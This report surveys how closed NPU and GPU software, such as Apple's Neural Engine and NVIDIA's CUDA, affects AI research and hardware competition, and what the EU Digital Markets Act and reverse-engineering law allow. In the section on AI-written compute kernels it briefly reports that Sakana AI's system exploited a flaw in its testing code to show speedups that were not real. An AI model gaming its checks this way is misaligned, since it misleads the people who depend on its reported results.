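Two of the most widely used open programs for running language models on Macs, MLX and llama.cpp, didn't use the Neural Engine when Kumaresan compared them in March 2026. Kumaresan doesn't say why, but their designs may explain it. MLX lets developers build a calculation while their program runs and change its size between steps, whereas Core ML takes a finished model and works best with fixed sizes. llama.cpp relies on compute kernels written for each kind of chip, and developers outside Apple can't write them for the Neural Engine.

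Apple's own machine-learning researchers built MLX around the GPU, even though they could presumably have asked colleagues for access to the engine. Lack of documentation therefore can't be the whole explanation in their case. Either the engine is a poor fit for a flexible research framework, or Apple didn't want to expose its private software through an open-source project.

llama.cpp did add support for Hexagon's matrix unit once its developers had a manual and help from Qualcomm's engineers. Apple has offered neither for the Neural Engine. The developers of llama.cpp aren't opposed to using it. Their speech-recognition program, whisper.cpp, uses the engine through Core ML for the part of the model that converts sound into an internal representation. That part processes a fixed length of audio in one pass, which is the kind of job Core ML handles well.

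### What researchers have gained from more open chips

Studies on Hexagon show how much researchers can do with a finished-model toolkit and when they need more. *Fast On-device LLM Inference with NPUs* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Qualcomm's closed toolkit to process long prompts faster. The NPU required inputs of a fixed size, so the software cut each prompt into equal pieces. It sent the few unusually large numbers, which int8 represents poorly, to other processors. On average, it processed prompts 22.4 times as fast as existing phone software and used 30.7 times less energy. Much of that existing software ran on the CPU or GPU, so the gain came largely from using the NPU at all and didn't require a language for writing compute kernels.

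*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, from the same year, did require one. Hexagon's matrix unit works on blocks of 32 rows, but a language model that writes one word at a time fills only one of them. The researchers used the idle rows to generate several answers to the same question at once, then picked the best. The phone fetches each weight once for all the answers, so the extra answers add little overhead. Small models using this method matched or beat larger ones that gave a single answer.

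To make it work, the researchers had to arrange compressed weights to suit the matrix unit and replace slow calculations with table lookups. Their multiplication ran up to 19 times as fast as a more conventional version on the same NPU. A developer using Core ML could also generate several answers at once, but couldn't write these optimizations for the Neural Engine. If the first attempt was slow, the developer would probably stop there, and the idea would look worse than it is.

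On NVIDIA's GPUs, the missing documentation covers a lower layer, and the gains from working around it have been smaller. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepGEMM, a library for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers. Its developers noticed that a new version of NVIDIA's compiler produced faster code. They compared the machine instructions and found that the compiler changed one undocumented bit in every other addition instruction. They edited their own compiled programs in a similar way, which improved performance by more than 10 percent in some cases. NVIDIA's compiler later began making the change automatically, so DeepSeek dropped the edit.

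*CuAsmRL* (He and Yoneki, 2025) automated this sort of work by training a program to reorder NVIDIA's machine instructions through trial and error. The program improved the performance of expert-tuned compute kernels by 9 percent on average and 26 percent at most. Gains of that size are worth a lot to a company with thousands of GPUs, but few academic projects depend on them.

These cases suggest that researchers gain most from the first few steps up the access scale. Being able to require that code run on a particular processor makes their measurements reliable, and writing compute kernels lets them test ideas the vendor didn't plan for. Controlling individual machine instructions mostly makes existing methods run somewhat faster.

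### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the hardware and software available at the time, and that this can let them beat better ideas. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the day were badly suited to them. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did similar work with a few GPUs, and the field grew quickly.

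If Hooker is right, a closed accelerator will attract little research even if its hardware is good. The Neural Engine fits that prediction. It is in more than a billion devices, yet only a handful of projects have programmed it directly, and people had to reverse engineer it to discover that it could train a neural network.

There is much less evidence that closing Apple's NPU has kept good ideas from succeeding. Most AI research needs large models and flexible programs, and GPUs support both. The restriction therefore has almost no effect on someone studying how a language model reasons or testing a new training method. The NPU is also built for the same matrix arithmetic as a GPU and is less flexible. An idea that suits neither chip, such as one that needs constant branching, wouldn't benefit even if Apple published everything about the NPU. Opening it might even help the ideas that already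 dominate, by giving them another chip to run on.

The people most likely to lose are those who study low-power computing, compilers or chip design, because a GPU can't replace the hardware they want to study. One of Bryngelson's tests suggests what they might find. It updates every point on a grid from its neighbours, as a simulation of spreading heat does, and repeats this 32 times in one program. On an M5, the engine was about 10 times as fast as the GPU and 49 times as energy-efficient. The comparison probably overstates the engine's advantage. In the matching test on an M2, the GPU achieved less than 1 percent of the efficiency it reached on convolutions, so it may have spent most of its energy on overhead that better code could avoid. Still, Apple presents the engine as a way to run finished AI models, so few people would have thought to try a physics simulation on it.

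The strongest reason to think the loss is small is that the engine is bad at generating text, which is now among the most common uses of AI. When Bryngelson generated text for 16 requests at once, the GPU was about 2.7 times as fast as the engine and 4.6 times as energy-efficient. Compressing the weights to int8 did not change the engine's speed, because each word required 40 to 50 small jobs and the fixed overhead of sending them outweighed the time saved on fetching weights.

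Apple nevertheless runs its own 20-billion-parameter model on the engine. On the same 20 maths problems, Simon found that Apple's model used about a third as much energy as the most energy-efficient open model, though it got the fewest answers right of the four models compared. The test doesn't cleanly compare processors, because Apple's model uses only 1 to 4 billion of its parameters at a time. But it shows that the engine can generate text with little energy when the same company designs the model, the compiler and the software that sends the jobs.

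Outsiders can use some of Apple's techniques. Apple's software includes a small draft model, which, judging by its name, guesses several words ahead so that the main model can check them together. The engine can then use each weight it fetches for several words. Bryngelson tried the same approach with a small open model, TinyLlama, and raised its speed from 35 tokens a second to between 42 and 56 on factual prose and up to 128 on repetitive text. Other parts of Apple's method are harder to study because Apple hasn't released its model's weights, so nobody outside the company can run the model on a GPU to measure how much of the saving comes from the engine.

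Hexagon may soon provide a better test of Hooker's argument, because its matrix unit has had a manual since March 2026. If the missing documentation was holding researchers back, many more studies with their own compute kernels for that unit should appear over the next year or two. Qualcomm released an open compiler at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell whether the manual or the compiler caused any increase.

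## What restricted access does to competition in AI hardware

Data-centre buyers choose their accelerators, and closed software can make it expensive to switch later. An NPU comes with a phone or laptop and isn't bought separately. Restricted access to NPUs affects competition mainly because the company that controls the platform also makes AI features that compete with outside apps.

### NVIDIA's share of the market

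NVIDIA has about 90 percent of the AI accelerator market, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Its chips make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing capacity, just over 60 percent, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest, according to data from the research group Epoch AI (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).

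Prices could explain part of the difference. Google pays its suppliers for TPUs, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit. If NVIDIA supplied 60 percent of the capacity at twice the price per unit, it would collect 75 percent of the spending. To collect 90 percent, it would have to charge six times as much as everyone else. The higher figure therefore probably also leaves out most of the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

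Those chips matter for judging competition because they do the same work without CUDA. Epoch AI estimated that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly in TPUs. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second.

Google now sells TPUs more widely too. In one week in October, OpenAI announced that it planned to buy them, and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*. Anthropic's filing for a share offering showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argues that a large customer can gain from adopting TPUs before using any, presumably because NVIDIA will offer better terms to a customer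 who can leave, bargaining power that a university with 50 GPUs lacks.

### What it costs to leave CUDA

Converting the source code is often the easy part of moving software to another company's chips. About a decade ago, AMD moved Caffe, an early neural-network framework with some 55,000 lines of code, from CUDA to HIP. AMD said that 99.6 percent of the code either needed no change or converted automatically, and that one developer finished the rest in under a week. This is AMD's own account of a favourable case, and Caffe was much simpler than the software that runs today's language models.

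Getting good performance takes longer. In December 2024, the same research firm timed large matrix multiplications on AMD's MI300X and NVIDIA's H100. The MI300X was slower despite its higher advertised speed. It reached about 620 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, or 47 percent of the roughly 1,307 advertised, while the H100 reached about 720, or 73 percent of its advertised 989. Software probably accounted for much of that gap, although power limits also hold chips below their peak. Both companies have released new chips and software since, so the gap may be quite different now.

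A buyer also has to check that the new chip produces the right answers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In September 2025, it reported that a fault in the TPU compiler had occasionally made Claude discard the most probable next word. Two steps of the calculation had used different precision and so ranked different words highest. Anthropic switched to a more exact method for choosing words and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. Its engineers already knew all three platforms well, and a company new to TPUs might have taken much longer to find the fault.

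Most of these costs don't depend on the number of accelerators, so they are a far greater burden for small buyers. Suppose that moving a company's software costs $10 million, an invented figure, and that a rival's accelerators are 20 percent cheaper for the same work. NVIDIA's best accelerators cost about $30,000 each, as 财联社 reported, so the company would save $6,000 on each one and break even at about 1,670. A company that needs 100,000 would save $600 million on hardware, but one that needs 100 should stay with NVIDIA because it would save only $600,000, less than the cost of moving its software.

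Buyers of the first kind own most of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But most of them rent much of it to other companies, whose programs may need CUDA. A cloud company that moves its own models to its own chip may still have to buy NVIDIA's GPUs for its customers. This may be one reason Google and Amazon remain large buyers of NVIDIA's chips even though they have strong alternatives.

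### Where portable layers still need the vendor

PyTorch removes much of the work of moving to another chip for people who only combine standard operations. It contains a version of each operation for each supported kind of chip and selects one when the program runs. The AMD version accepts "cuda" as the device name, so many programs run unmodified. For matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls the chip maker's library, which is cuBLAS on an NVIDIA GPU. If that library is slow, every PyTorch program that relies on it is slow, and if the library is closed source, only the chip maker can fix it.

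Triton works at the next layer down, compiling a single compute kernel for NVIDIA's or AMD's GPUs. The result should be correct on both, but it may be fast on only one. Suppose a kernel multiplies matrices in blocks, and each step needs two fp16 blocks of 128 by 64 numbers, which together take up 32 KB. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the kernel holds the blocks for four steps at once, which takes 128 KB. That fits in the fast local memory of an H100 core, which has up to 228 KB available, but not in the 64 KB of an MI300X core. The researcher has to choose smaller blocks or fewer steps for AMD's chip and then measure the speed again. On NVIDIA's GPUs, Triton also depends on the closed ptxas compiler.

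ONNX is a file format for trained models that defines a standard list of operations. The program that runs the file passes parts of the model to plug-ins for particular chips, and usually uses the CPU for any parts the plug-ins don't support. A model with one unsupported operation in the middle may therefore work on a new chip but be too slow to use.

These layers help rivals most by letting them do the conversion work once, so that each customer doesn't have to pay for it separately. A new chip maker that writes a good PyTorch back end can support thousands of existing models. Rivals have more trouble keeping up with new methods, because researchers often write them for NVIDIA's hardware first. FlashAttention-3, released in 2024, relies on features of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, so other vendors had to write their own fast versions of attention.

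### Compute kernels written by AI

If AI can write fast compute kernels for any chip, tuning should become much cheaper, but early results were modest. KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford researchers, tested whether language models could write faster GPU code for 250 PyTorch tasks. Without extra help, the best models produced correct code at least as fast as PyTorch's in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Google DeepMind did better that year with AlphaEvolve, which generates many candidate programs and keeps improving the best ones. It sped up an important compute kernel for training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

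Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the KernelBench score is a poor guide to what they can do now. The Gemini result is more relevant to competition because the kernel was for Google's TPUs, and the gain therefore didn't depend on the large stock of existing CUDA code. But AlphaEvolve could test each candidate on real hardware, and it started from a working version that Google's engineers had written.

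Neither result measures how hard it is to leave CUDA. A better test would give a small team and an AI system a complete CUDA application and record how long they take to match its speed and accuracy on another chip. Much of that time would go to checking the work. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its system had made some compute kernels 10 to 100 times as fast. Some of the largest gains weren't real, and the company later acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing code.

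By making programming easier, AI makes level 4 access more valuable, because a compute kernel is useful only if the chip can load it. AI would help a company that wants to move from NVIDIA to AMD, but a developer with only level 2 access to the Neural Engine could use it to rearrange the model, not to write new code for the engine.

### What competition authorities have alleged

Competition authorities have examined NVIDIA on several grounds, including software. The table separates what they suspected from what they had found by the end of 2025. The authorities may have gone further since then.

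| Authority | Allegation or concern | Finding | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Press reports in 2024 described complaints that NVIDIA makes switching difficult and penalises buyers who also use rival chips | None | No public charges |
| European Commission | Whether NVIDIA ties its products together, and whether buying the software company Run:ai would harm competition | The purchase raised no competition concerns | Purchase approved without conditions in December 2024 |
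| French competition authority | A 2024 opinion on generative AI raised the industry's dependence on CUDA as a risk | No finding of wrongdoing | No public charges, after an unannounced inspection in 2023 |
| China's market regulator | That NVIDIA broke the conditions on its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox | A preliminary finding in September 2025 that NVIDIA had broken competition law | Investigation continuing |

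The French opinion addresses closed software most directly, but it is a study of the industry, and its warning about dependence doesn't establish that NVIDIA abused its position. The American complaints mostly concern sales practices, and a company could penalise disloyal customers even if all its software were open. NVIDIA says it "wins on merit" and denied reports that the department had sent it a subpoena.

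Run:ai makes software that shares a data centre's GPUs among many jobs, and it supported only NVIDIA's chips. The European Commission examined whether NVIDIA could use its purchase of Run:ai to weaken competing software, and concluded that customers would still have good alternatives. When the deal closed, Run:ai announced plans to open-source its software, which would let others adapt it to rival chips.

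China's case is about whether NVIDIA kept its promises to supply Chinese customers fairly, not to force them to buy its products together, and to keep its products compatible with other companies' products. The regulator published few details of its preliminary finding. US export rules also prevented NVIDIA from selling its best chips to China, and the announcement came while the two governments were negotiating over trade, so the case is weak evidence about CUDA. None of the four authorities had found NVIDIA's software licences illegal, including the CUDA clause on translation layers.

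### China, where buyers had to switch

Export controls have forced many Chinese companies to leave NVIDIA despite the difficulty of switching. In the first half of 2026, NVIDIA shipped 678,000 accelerators to China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose 86 percent to 572,000. That gave NVIDIA 34 percent of the market and Huawei 28 percent, according to figures from the research company IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). These figures are chip counts, so a weak accelerator counts as much as a strong one. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA still leads in training the most advanced models.

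DeepSeek has had trouble with Huawei's chips, but its recent record is better. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that using the chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware. On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers, with support for both NVIDIA's and Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In December, it added to DeepInfer the code it uses in its live service on Huawei's Ascend chips.

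TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of that service on Ascend 950 hardware. The average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. 叶 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* that DeepSeek put revenue, before costs, at 118 yuan per card per hour at off-peak prices.

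The wait is short in large part because the system reuses results from a shared store. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that 97.2 percent of the input matched text the system had already processed. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. DeepSeek hasn't released all the software for this store or for balancing work between servers, so a company that installs DeepInfer shouldn't expect the same figures.

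DeepSeek's engineers reworked the calculations, the movement of data and the communication between chips to suit Ascend, because a simple conversion would have wasted much of the hardware's speed. They could do this because Huawei lets outsiders write compute kernels. Other companies can now build on the released code under the permissive Apache licence. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes the earlier work of adapting to Ascend as slow and costly. DeepSeek has reduced that work for others. Without a matched test on NVIDIA's chips, however, DeepSeek's figures don't show how much performance it gave up by moving.

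Software is no longer the main limit on Huawei, and may never have been. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as NVIDIA. Its Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. An actual H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, plus its share of the power used by the rest of the server.

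Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to large accelerators. Epoch AI considered a 2028 scenario in which Huawei adds to its domestic supply by smuggling in ten times as much. Huawei would then have about as much memory as NVIDIA, but NVIDIA is expected to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would still be only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's. Better software could narrow the difference in how well companies use their chips, but it wouldn't fix the memory shortage.

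Huawei held back the worldwide launch of its AI chips in September because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Opening CANN, the software for its Ascend chips, may therefore attract developers before Huawei gains many customers outside China.

### Other reasons for NVIDIA's lead

NVIDIA might lead even if its software were completely open. It had a head start, since CUDA had been available for nine years when AMD introduced ROCm. It also redesigns its chips almost every year and has secured a large share of the advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. *Nvidia's Risky Business* (Thompson, 2026) describes how NVIDIA has been finding new ways for its customers to raise funds, which matters because customers buy accelerators only if they can pay for the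 data centres to put them in.

NVIDIA's earlier start is hard to separate from lock-in. NVIDIA has worked on CUDA for years, and its libraries are now better than its rivals', which is a legitimate reason to buy its chips. But over those years its customers also accumulated programs that are expensive to move to other chips.

NVIDIA's prices give a rough upper limit on what lock-in could be worth. Its profit margin is about 75 percent, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's, according to 财联社. If that is the margin over production costs, a $30,000 accelerator costs about $7,500 to make. A rival with the same costs and a 55 percent margin would charge about $16,700. The $13,300 difference reflects everything that lets NVIDIA charge more, including speed, reliable supply and the cost of switching, so lock-in's share of it is unknown.

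The inference market should help distinguish these explanations. Running a finished model takes less custom software than developing a new one, so if switching costs were the main reason for NVIDIA's lead, rivals should do better in inference. Yet Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported in June that NVIDIA's lead was extending into that market. Chip quality and supply are therefore probably important, though DeepSeek's work on Ascend shows that serving a large model quickly still takes a lot of custom software.

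AMD's small share supports the same conclusion. Its data-centre GPUs are at level 5 apart from their firmware, so openness alone doesn't win the market. Google has gained ground with a partly closed compiler and no manual for the TPU's instructions. Broadcom's chief executive said that the newest TPU matches or beats NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That is a supplier's claim, but buyers have committed enough money to suggest they take it seriously.

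Closed software now seems to be a barrier that the largest buyers can overcome, and several have. It is a more serious barrier for universities, small companies and cloud customers whose programs depend on CUDA. They may still benefit from the large buyers' work, since much of it ends up in PyTorch and other shared software.

### Phones and laptops

An app developer can't replace a closed NPU with a different one, because the customer has already chosen the device. The developer can support each vendor's NPU, use the GPU, or send the work to a data centre.

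Supporting every NPU means using separate tools from Apple, Qualcomm, Google, MediaTek, Samsung, Intel and AMD, which accept different operations and number formats. To run three models on all seven companies' NPUs, a developer has to convert and test 21 combinations, before counting different generations of each chip. On GPUs, the developer can cover Apple's devices with Metal and most other devices with one other interface, such as Vulkan. The GPU may use several times as much energy, but this drains the customer's battery and saves the developer from paying for the extra testing.

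In 2017, Google tried to solve this on Android by introducing the Neural Networks API, a common interface to different companies' accelerators. Phone makers supplied the drivers, and the supported operations varied from phone to phone. Google deprecated the interface in 2024 and now directs developers to LiteRT, which it can update separately from the operating system. LiteRT still relies on each chip maker's compiler, so developers can request an NPU through one interface, but the NPUs still behave differently.

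Sending the work to a data centre avoids these differences but adds a running cost. The feature also stops working without a connection, and the user's data leaves the device. The developer's money goes to cloud companies, which spend much of it on data-centre accelerators. Poor NPU tools may therefore add a little to the demand for NVIDIA's chips, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

Apple faces less of this trouble because it controls the platform. It builds its features for a few chips that it designed, and its own programs can load adapters onto a shared model. Outside developers can call Apple's built-in language model through a public framework, which helps small apps by saving their customers a download of several gigabytes. A company with a competing language model gains nothing from this, because it must supply its own weights and hope that Core AI places the model well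 on the hardware. The EU's interoperability rules could affect how much of this advantage Apple can keep.

There is little evidence yet that customers have lost good apps as a result. Draw Things, for example, is a competitive image generator that works within Apple's rules. The disadvantage should be greatest for features that run all day on a phone, such as live transcription, because users would likely notice the extra energy use and iOS limits what an app can do with the GPU in the background.

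## Legal and community routes to access

When a vendor doesn't offer the access developers want, regulators can sometimes require it. Developers can also reverse engineer the vendor's software and, on some devices, replace it.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services and devices use, according to the European Commission's *Interoperability*. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Interoperability by Design or Denial* (2025) lists the systems covered as Apple's iOS and iPadOS, Google's Android and Microsoft's Windows. The duty doesn't cover macOS, so it wouldn't help a researcher who studies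 the Neural Engine on a Mac.

The Neural Engine looks like a feature of this kind, because iPhone apps can reach it only through iOS. But Article 6(7) requires only equal treatment. If Apple's own features use the same compiler as outside apps, an outside developer probably can't use the article to demand a manual of the machine instructions.

A request for something Apple keeps for itself, such as adapters, would be stronger. Simon reports that in version 27 of its systems, Apple stopped supporting outside developers' adapters for its built-in language model but still uses its own. Simon assumes that Apple retrains its adapters for each release and that outside developers' adapters would break at every update. That is a real difficulty, but some developers might accept the extra work of retraining.

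### The decisions on Apple

In March 2025, the European Commission adopted two decisions specifying what Apple must do. The Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* lists nine features covered by the first decision. These features help iPhones work with other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices, and include notifications, file transfers and automatic Wi-Fi connection. None involves the Neural Engine or on-device models. One is called "background execution", but it applies to apps that work with a connected device, so it doesn't help developers who want to run a model in the background.

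The second decision sets rules for requests about any other iOS or iPadOS feature. A developer could use it to ask for a setting that requires the Neural Engine. Apple would have 20 working days to decide whether the request was eligible, 40 more to present a plan, and then 6, 12 or 18 months to build the feature, depending on difficulty. It normally has to release the feature within 24 months of the request.

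Developers can also ask Apple to explain how a feature works before they request access to it. Apple's *Requesting interoperability with iOS and iPadOS in the European Union* says these queries can cover capabilities that only Apple's own products use. Apple normally answers within 20 working days and shares the answer with other developers after removing business secrets. For a researcher, this may be the easiest way to get official information about the engine. A developer could ask, for example, how iOS loads adapters onto a shared model.

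None of 56 interoperability requests on Apple's public tracker had led to a new solution by 22 March 2026, according to *Apple keeps challenging its interoperability obligations under the DMA* (2026) by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a campaign group. Apple had closed 43 of them, 27 confidentially.

FSFE has intervened against Apple in court, and its headline figure is a little harsh because the tracker starts in May 2025 and even a simple request can take about nine months under the Commission's timetable. The rejections are better evidence than that figure. Apple cited technical grounds for rejecting 10 of the 16 closed requests whose details are public.

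One of the rejected requests resembles what a compiler developer might want on the Neural Engine. In May 2025, the developers of iSH, an app that emulates another computer system, asked Apple for just-in-time compilation, which lets a program generate machine code as it runs (Trusted Future, *Interop Tracker*, 2025). Safari already uses this technique inside a sandbox. FSFE reports that Apple refused on the grounds that just-in-time compilation outside browsers isn't a feature iOS controls. A developer who wanted to load outside code onto the Neural Engine would have a weaker case than iSH, because there is no sign that any of Apple's own apps bypass its compiler.

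### The decision on Google

The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 on Google concerns NPUs much more directly. It specifies how Google must let other AI services compete with its Gemini assistant on Android. Two of the 11 features in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* concern on-device models. Google must give other companies' services equal access to the models built into Android, such as Gemini Nano. It must also let those companies install and run their own models "under the same hardware‑resource and background‑execution conditions" as Google's, and share those models with other apps.

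The Commission's summary doesn't mention NPUs. But if Gemini Nano runs on a phone's NPU, other companies' models should presumably get comparable access to it.

The requirement became less strict before the decision was final. The April draft would have let outsiders use the same privileged interfaces as AICore, or equivalent ones. AICore is the Android service that runs Google's models. The July version gives outsiders the same functions as AICore's models, except those "available only to internal operating system components", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). If Google classed its control over NPU scheduling as internal, outsiders could lose much of the benefit.

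Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply on its own phones and other manufacturers' Android phones. An AI company could then run its model and Gemini Nano on the same phone and compare their speed and energy use. The decision is about running finished models, so it probably won't bring the Pixel's NPU to level 4.

### The integrity exception and the court cases

Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. The Commission read this narrowly in Apple's case, noting that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as further grounds. It also held that Apple couldn't refuse access merely because it didn't trust other companies. The Commission was more lenient with Google, which may require certification before an assistant can use five sensitive features. These include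 operating other apps on the screen, but not running an outside model.

The exception would probably cover Apple's signature check on the Neural Engine, because an unsupported command can crash the M1's firmware and some iPads contain an M1. Apple would find it much harder to justify refusing a setting that requires the engine.

Apple and Google both object to the rules more broadly. In Axios' *Scoop* (2025), an Apple spokesperson called the process "unreasonable, costly" and harmful to innovation. Apple (2024) argued that the EU's approach would force users to open their most sensitive data to other companies, and Apple (2025) asked for the DMA's repeal. Apple also sent the Commission 38 pages of warnings about the draft measures for Google, according to heise online's *Dispute over EU AI orders*. Google argues that Android is already open and that the Commission's orders would weaken privacy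 and security, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

The privacy objection is strongest for features that read a user's screen or messages, and weak for an NPU, which only has to process data the app already holds. As a compromise on security, CEPA's *Making Interoperability Work* proposes giving outsiders equivalent functions without the private interfaces beneath them. That would suit the Neural Engine well, because Apple's daemon could still control it.

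The courts haven't yet decided whether the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) is lawful. On 8 July 2026, the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper. The court ruled Apple's argument against the duty inadmissible because the duty wasn't the legal basis for the designation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*, 2026).

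In a second case, Apple is challenging the decision on its request process. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple* that Apple argues Article 6(7) is disproportionate and the Commission exceeded its powers. The Commission replies that its measures don't let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code. This may help the Commission in court, but it also shows that researchers could expect to learn little about the chip itself. Google filed its own case on 28 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Filing a case doesn't suspend an EU decision, so Google still has to prepare for the 2027 deadline unless the court orders otherwise.

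### What the law says about reverse engineering

Developers who reverse-engineer the Neural Engine's interfaces rely on a different part of the law. Singh's *ANE Training* cites the US court case *Sega v. Accolade* and section 1201(f) of US copyright law. Bryngelson describes the work behind ANEForge as reverse engineering for interoperability and research, done on the author's own hardware and without redistributing Apple's code.

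Accolade, a games company, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. Sega's standard licence would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of Accolade's games, so Accolade didn't sign it. Its engineers bought a console and three games, disassembled the games' code, and looked for the parts they had in common. They wrote a manual describing what the console required of a game, and Accolade used it to create new games.

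Sega sued because disassembly involves copying the code. In 1992, a federal appeals court sided with Accolade, holding that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to get at a program's functional elements and the person has a legitimate reason to want them. Similarly, the projects that reached the Neural Engine studied Apple's software to find out how to call it and then wrote their own.

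Section 1201 generally forbids people to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they copy nothing. Subsection (f) makes an exception for someone who has the right to use a program and needs to analyse it so that an independently written program can work with it. The exception applies only if the information they need isn't already readily available and interoperability is their sole purpose.

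Most work on the Neural Engine may not need this exception, because Apple's firmware is unencrypted and reading it probably doesn't involve bypassing an access control. It is less clear whether the tinygrad developers needed the exception when they patched macOS to give themselves an entitlement. A court would have to decide whether the entitlement controls access to a copyrighted program or only to a piece of hardware. In 2004, an appeals court rejected a similar claim by the printer maker Lexmark, partly because anyone who bought the printer could already read the program that Lexmark said it was protecting.

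European law is clearer about contracts. Under Article 6 of the EU software directive, someone with the right to use a program may decompile it if that is indispensable for making another program work with it. They may decompile only the necessary parts, and only if the information they need isn't already readily available. Under Article 8, any contract term that takes away this right is void.

The European right is narrow, however. People may use what they learn only for interoperability, and may pass it on only when interoperability requires it. A developer who decompiles Apple's runtime to write something like ANEForge has a good argument, and a stronger one than a researcher who decompiles the compiler just to describe how the chip works. The directive separately lets users observe and test a program while running it, which should protect most benchmarking.

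### Apple's licence and the untested questions

Apple's software licence prohibits decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering, except where the law doesn't allow such a restriction. In the EU, the licence therefore doesn't override the right to decompile for interoperability. Simon decided not to risk breaching the licence and studied Apple's language model only from the outside, using tools that come with macOS.

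It is less clear whether US law overrides Apple's ban on reverse engineering. Accolade had no contract with Sega that barred disassembly, whereas Mac owners accept Apple's terms. Two appeals courts have since enforced such terms. In the second case, from 2005, volunteers had built a free server for Blizzard's online games after agreeing not to reverse engineer them. The court held that they had given up their fair use right by accepting the licence. It also rejected their defence under section 1201(f), in part because the server let people play pirated copies. Neither decision binds the federal courts in California, where Apple is based.

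In a related case, Apple sued Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones to security researchers, for copying iOS. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that this copying was fair use. The courts never resolved Apple's claim that Corellium had bypassed its locks, because the two companies had already settled it.

No court appears to have ruled on direct use of the Neural Engine. It is unclear whether Apple could enforce its licence against a researcher who publishes the engine's interfaces, or whether measuring a chip counts as interoperability. Apple seems unlikely to sue over academic work, since it would gain little and attract bad publicity, but a company planning a product would have to take the risk more seriously.

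Even a clear legal right to study these interfaces wouldn't oblige Apple to distribute iPhone apps that use them, and Apple's review rules still prohibit private interfaces. Bryngelson recommends Core ML for any software that developers intend to ship.

### The Linux rule for accelerators

Linux developers also have leverage, because a vendor that wants its driver in the official Linux kernel has to meet their conditions. The maintainers of the kernel's accelerator drivers require open software in user space, the part of the system where ordinary programs run. In practice, a vendor has to publish a working compiler and runtime along with the driver.

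Linux developers have a technical reason for this. They try never to break the interfaces that programs use, so they may have to maintain a new interface for decades. If the meaning of the commands sent to a chip is recorded only in a closed compiler, they can't test their changes or check whether one program's commands could read another's memory.

The rule for accelerators followed a dispute over Habana Labs, an Israeli chip maker that Intel bought in 2019. Linux kernel maintainers accepted Habana's driver that year as a miscellaneous device, although Habana's compiler was closed. The maintainers of the graphics drivers complained that Habana had avoided their rule requiring GPU makers to provide open user-space software.

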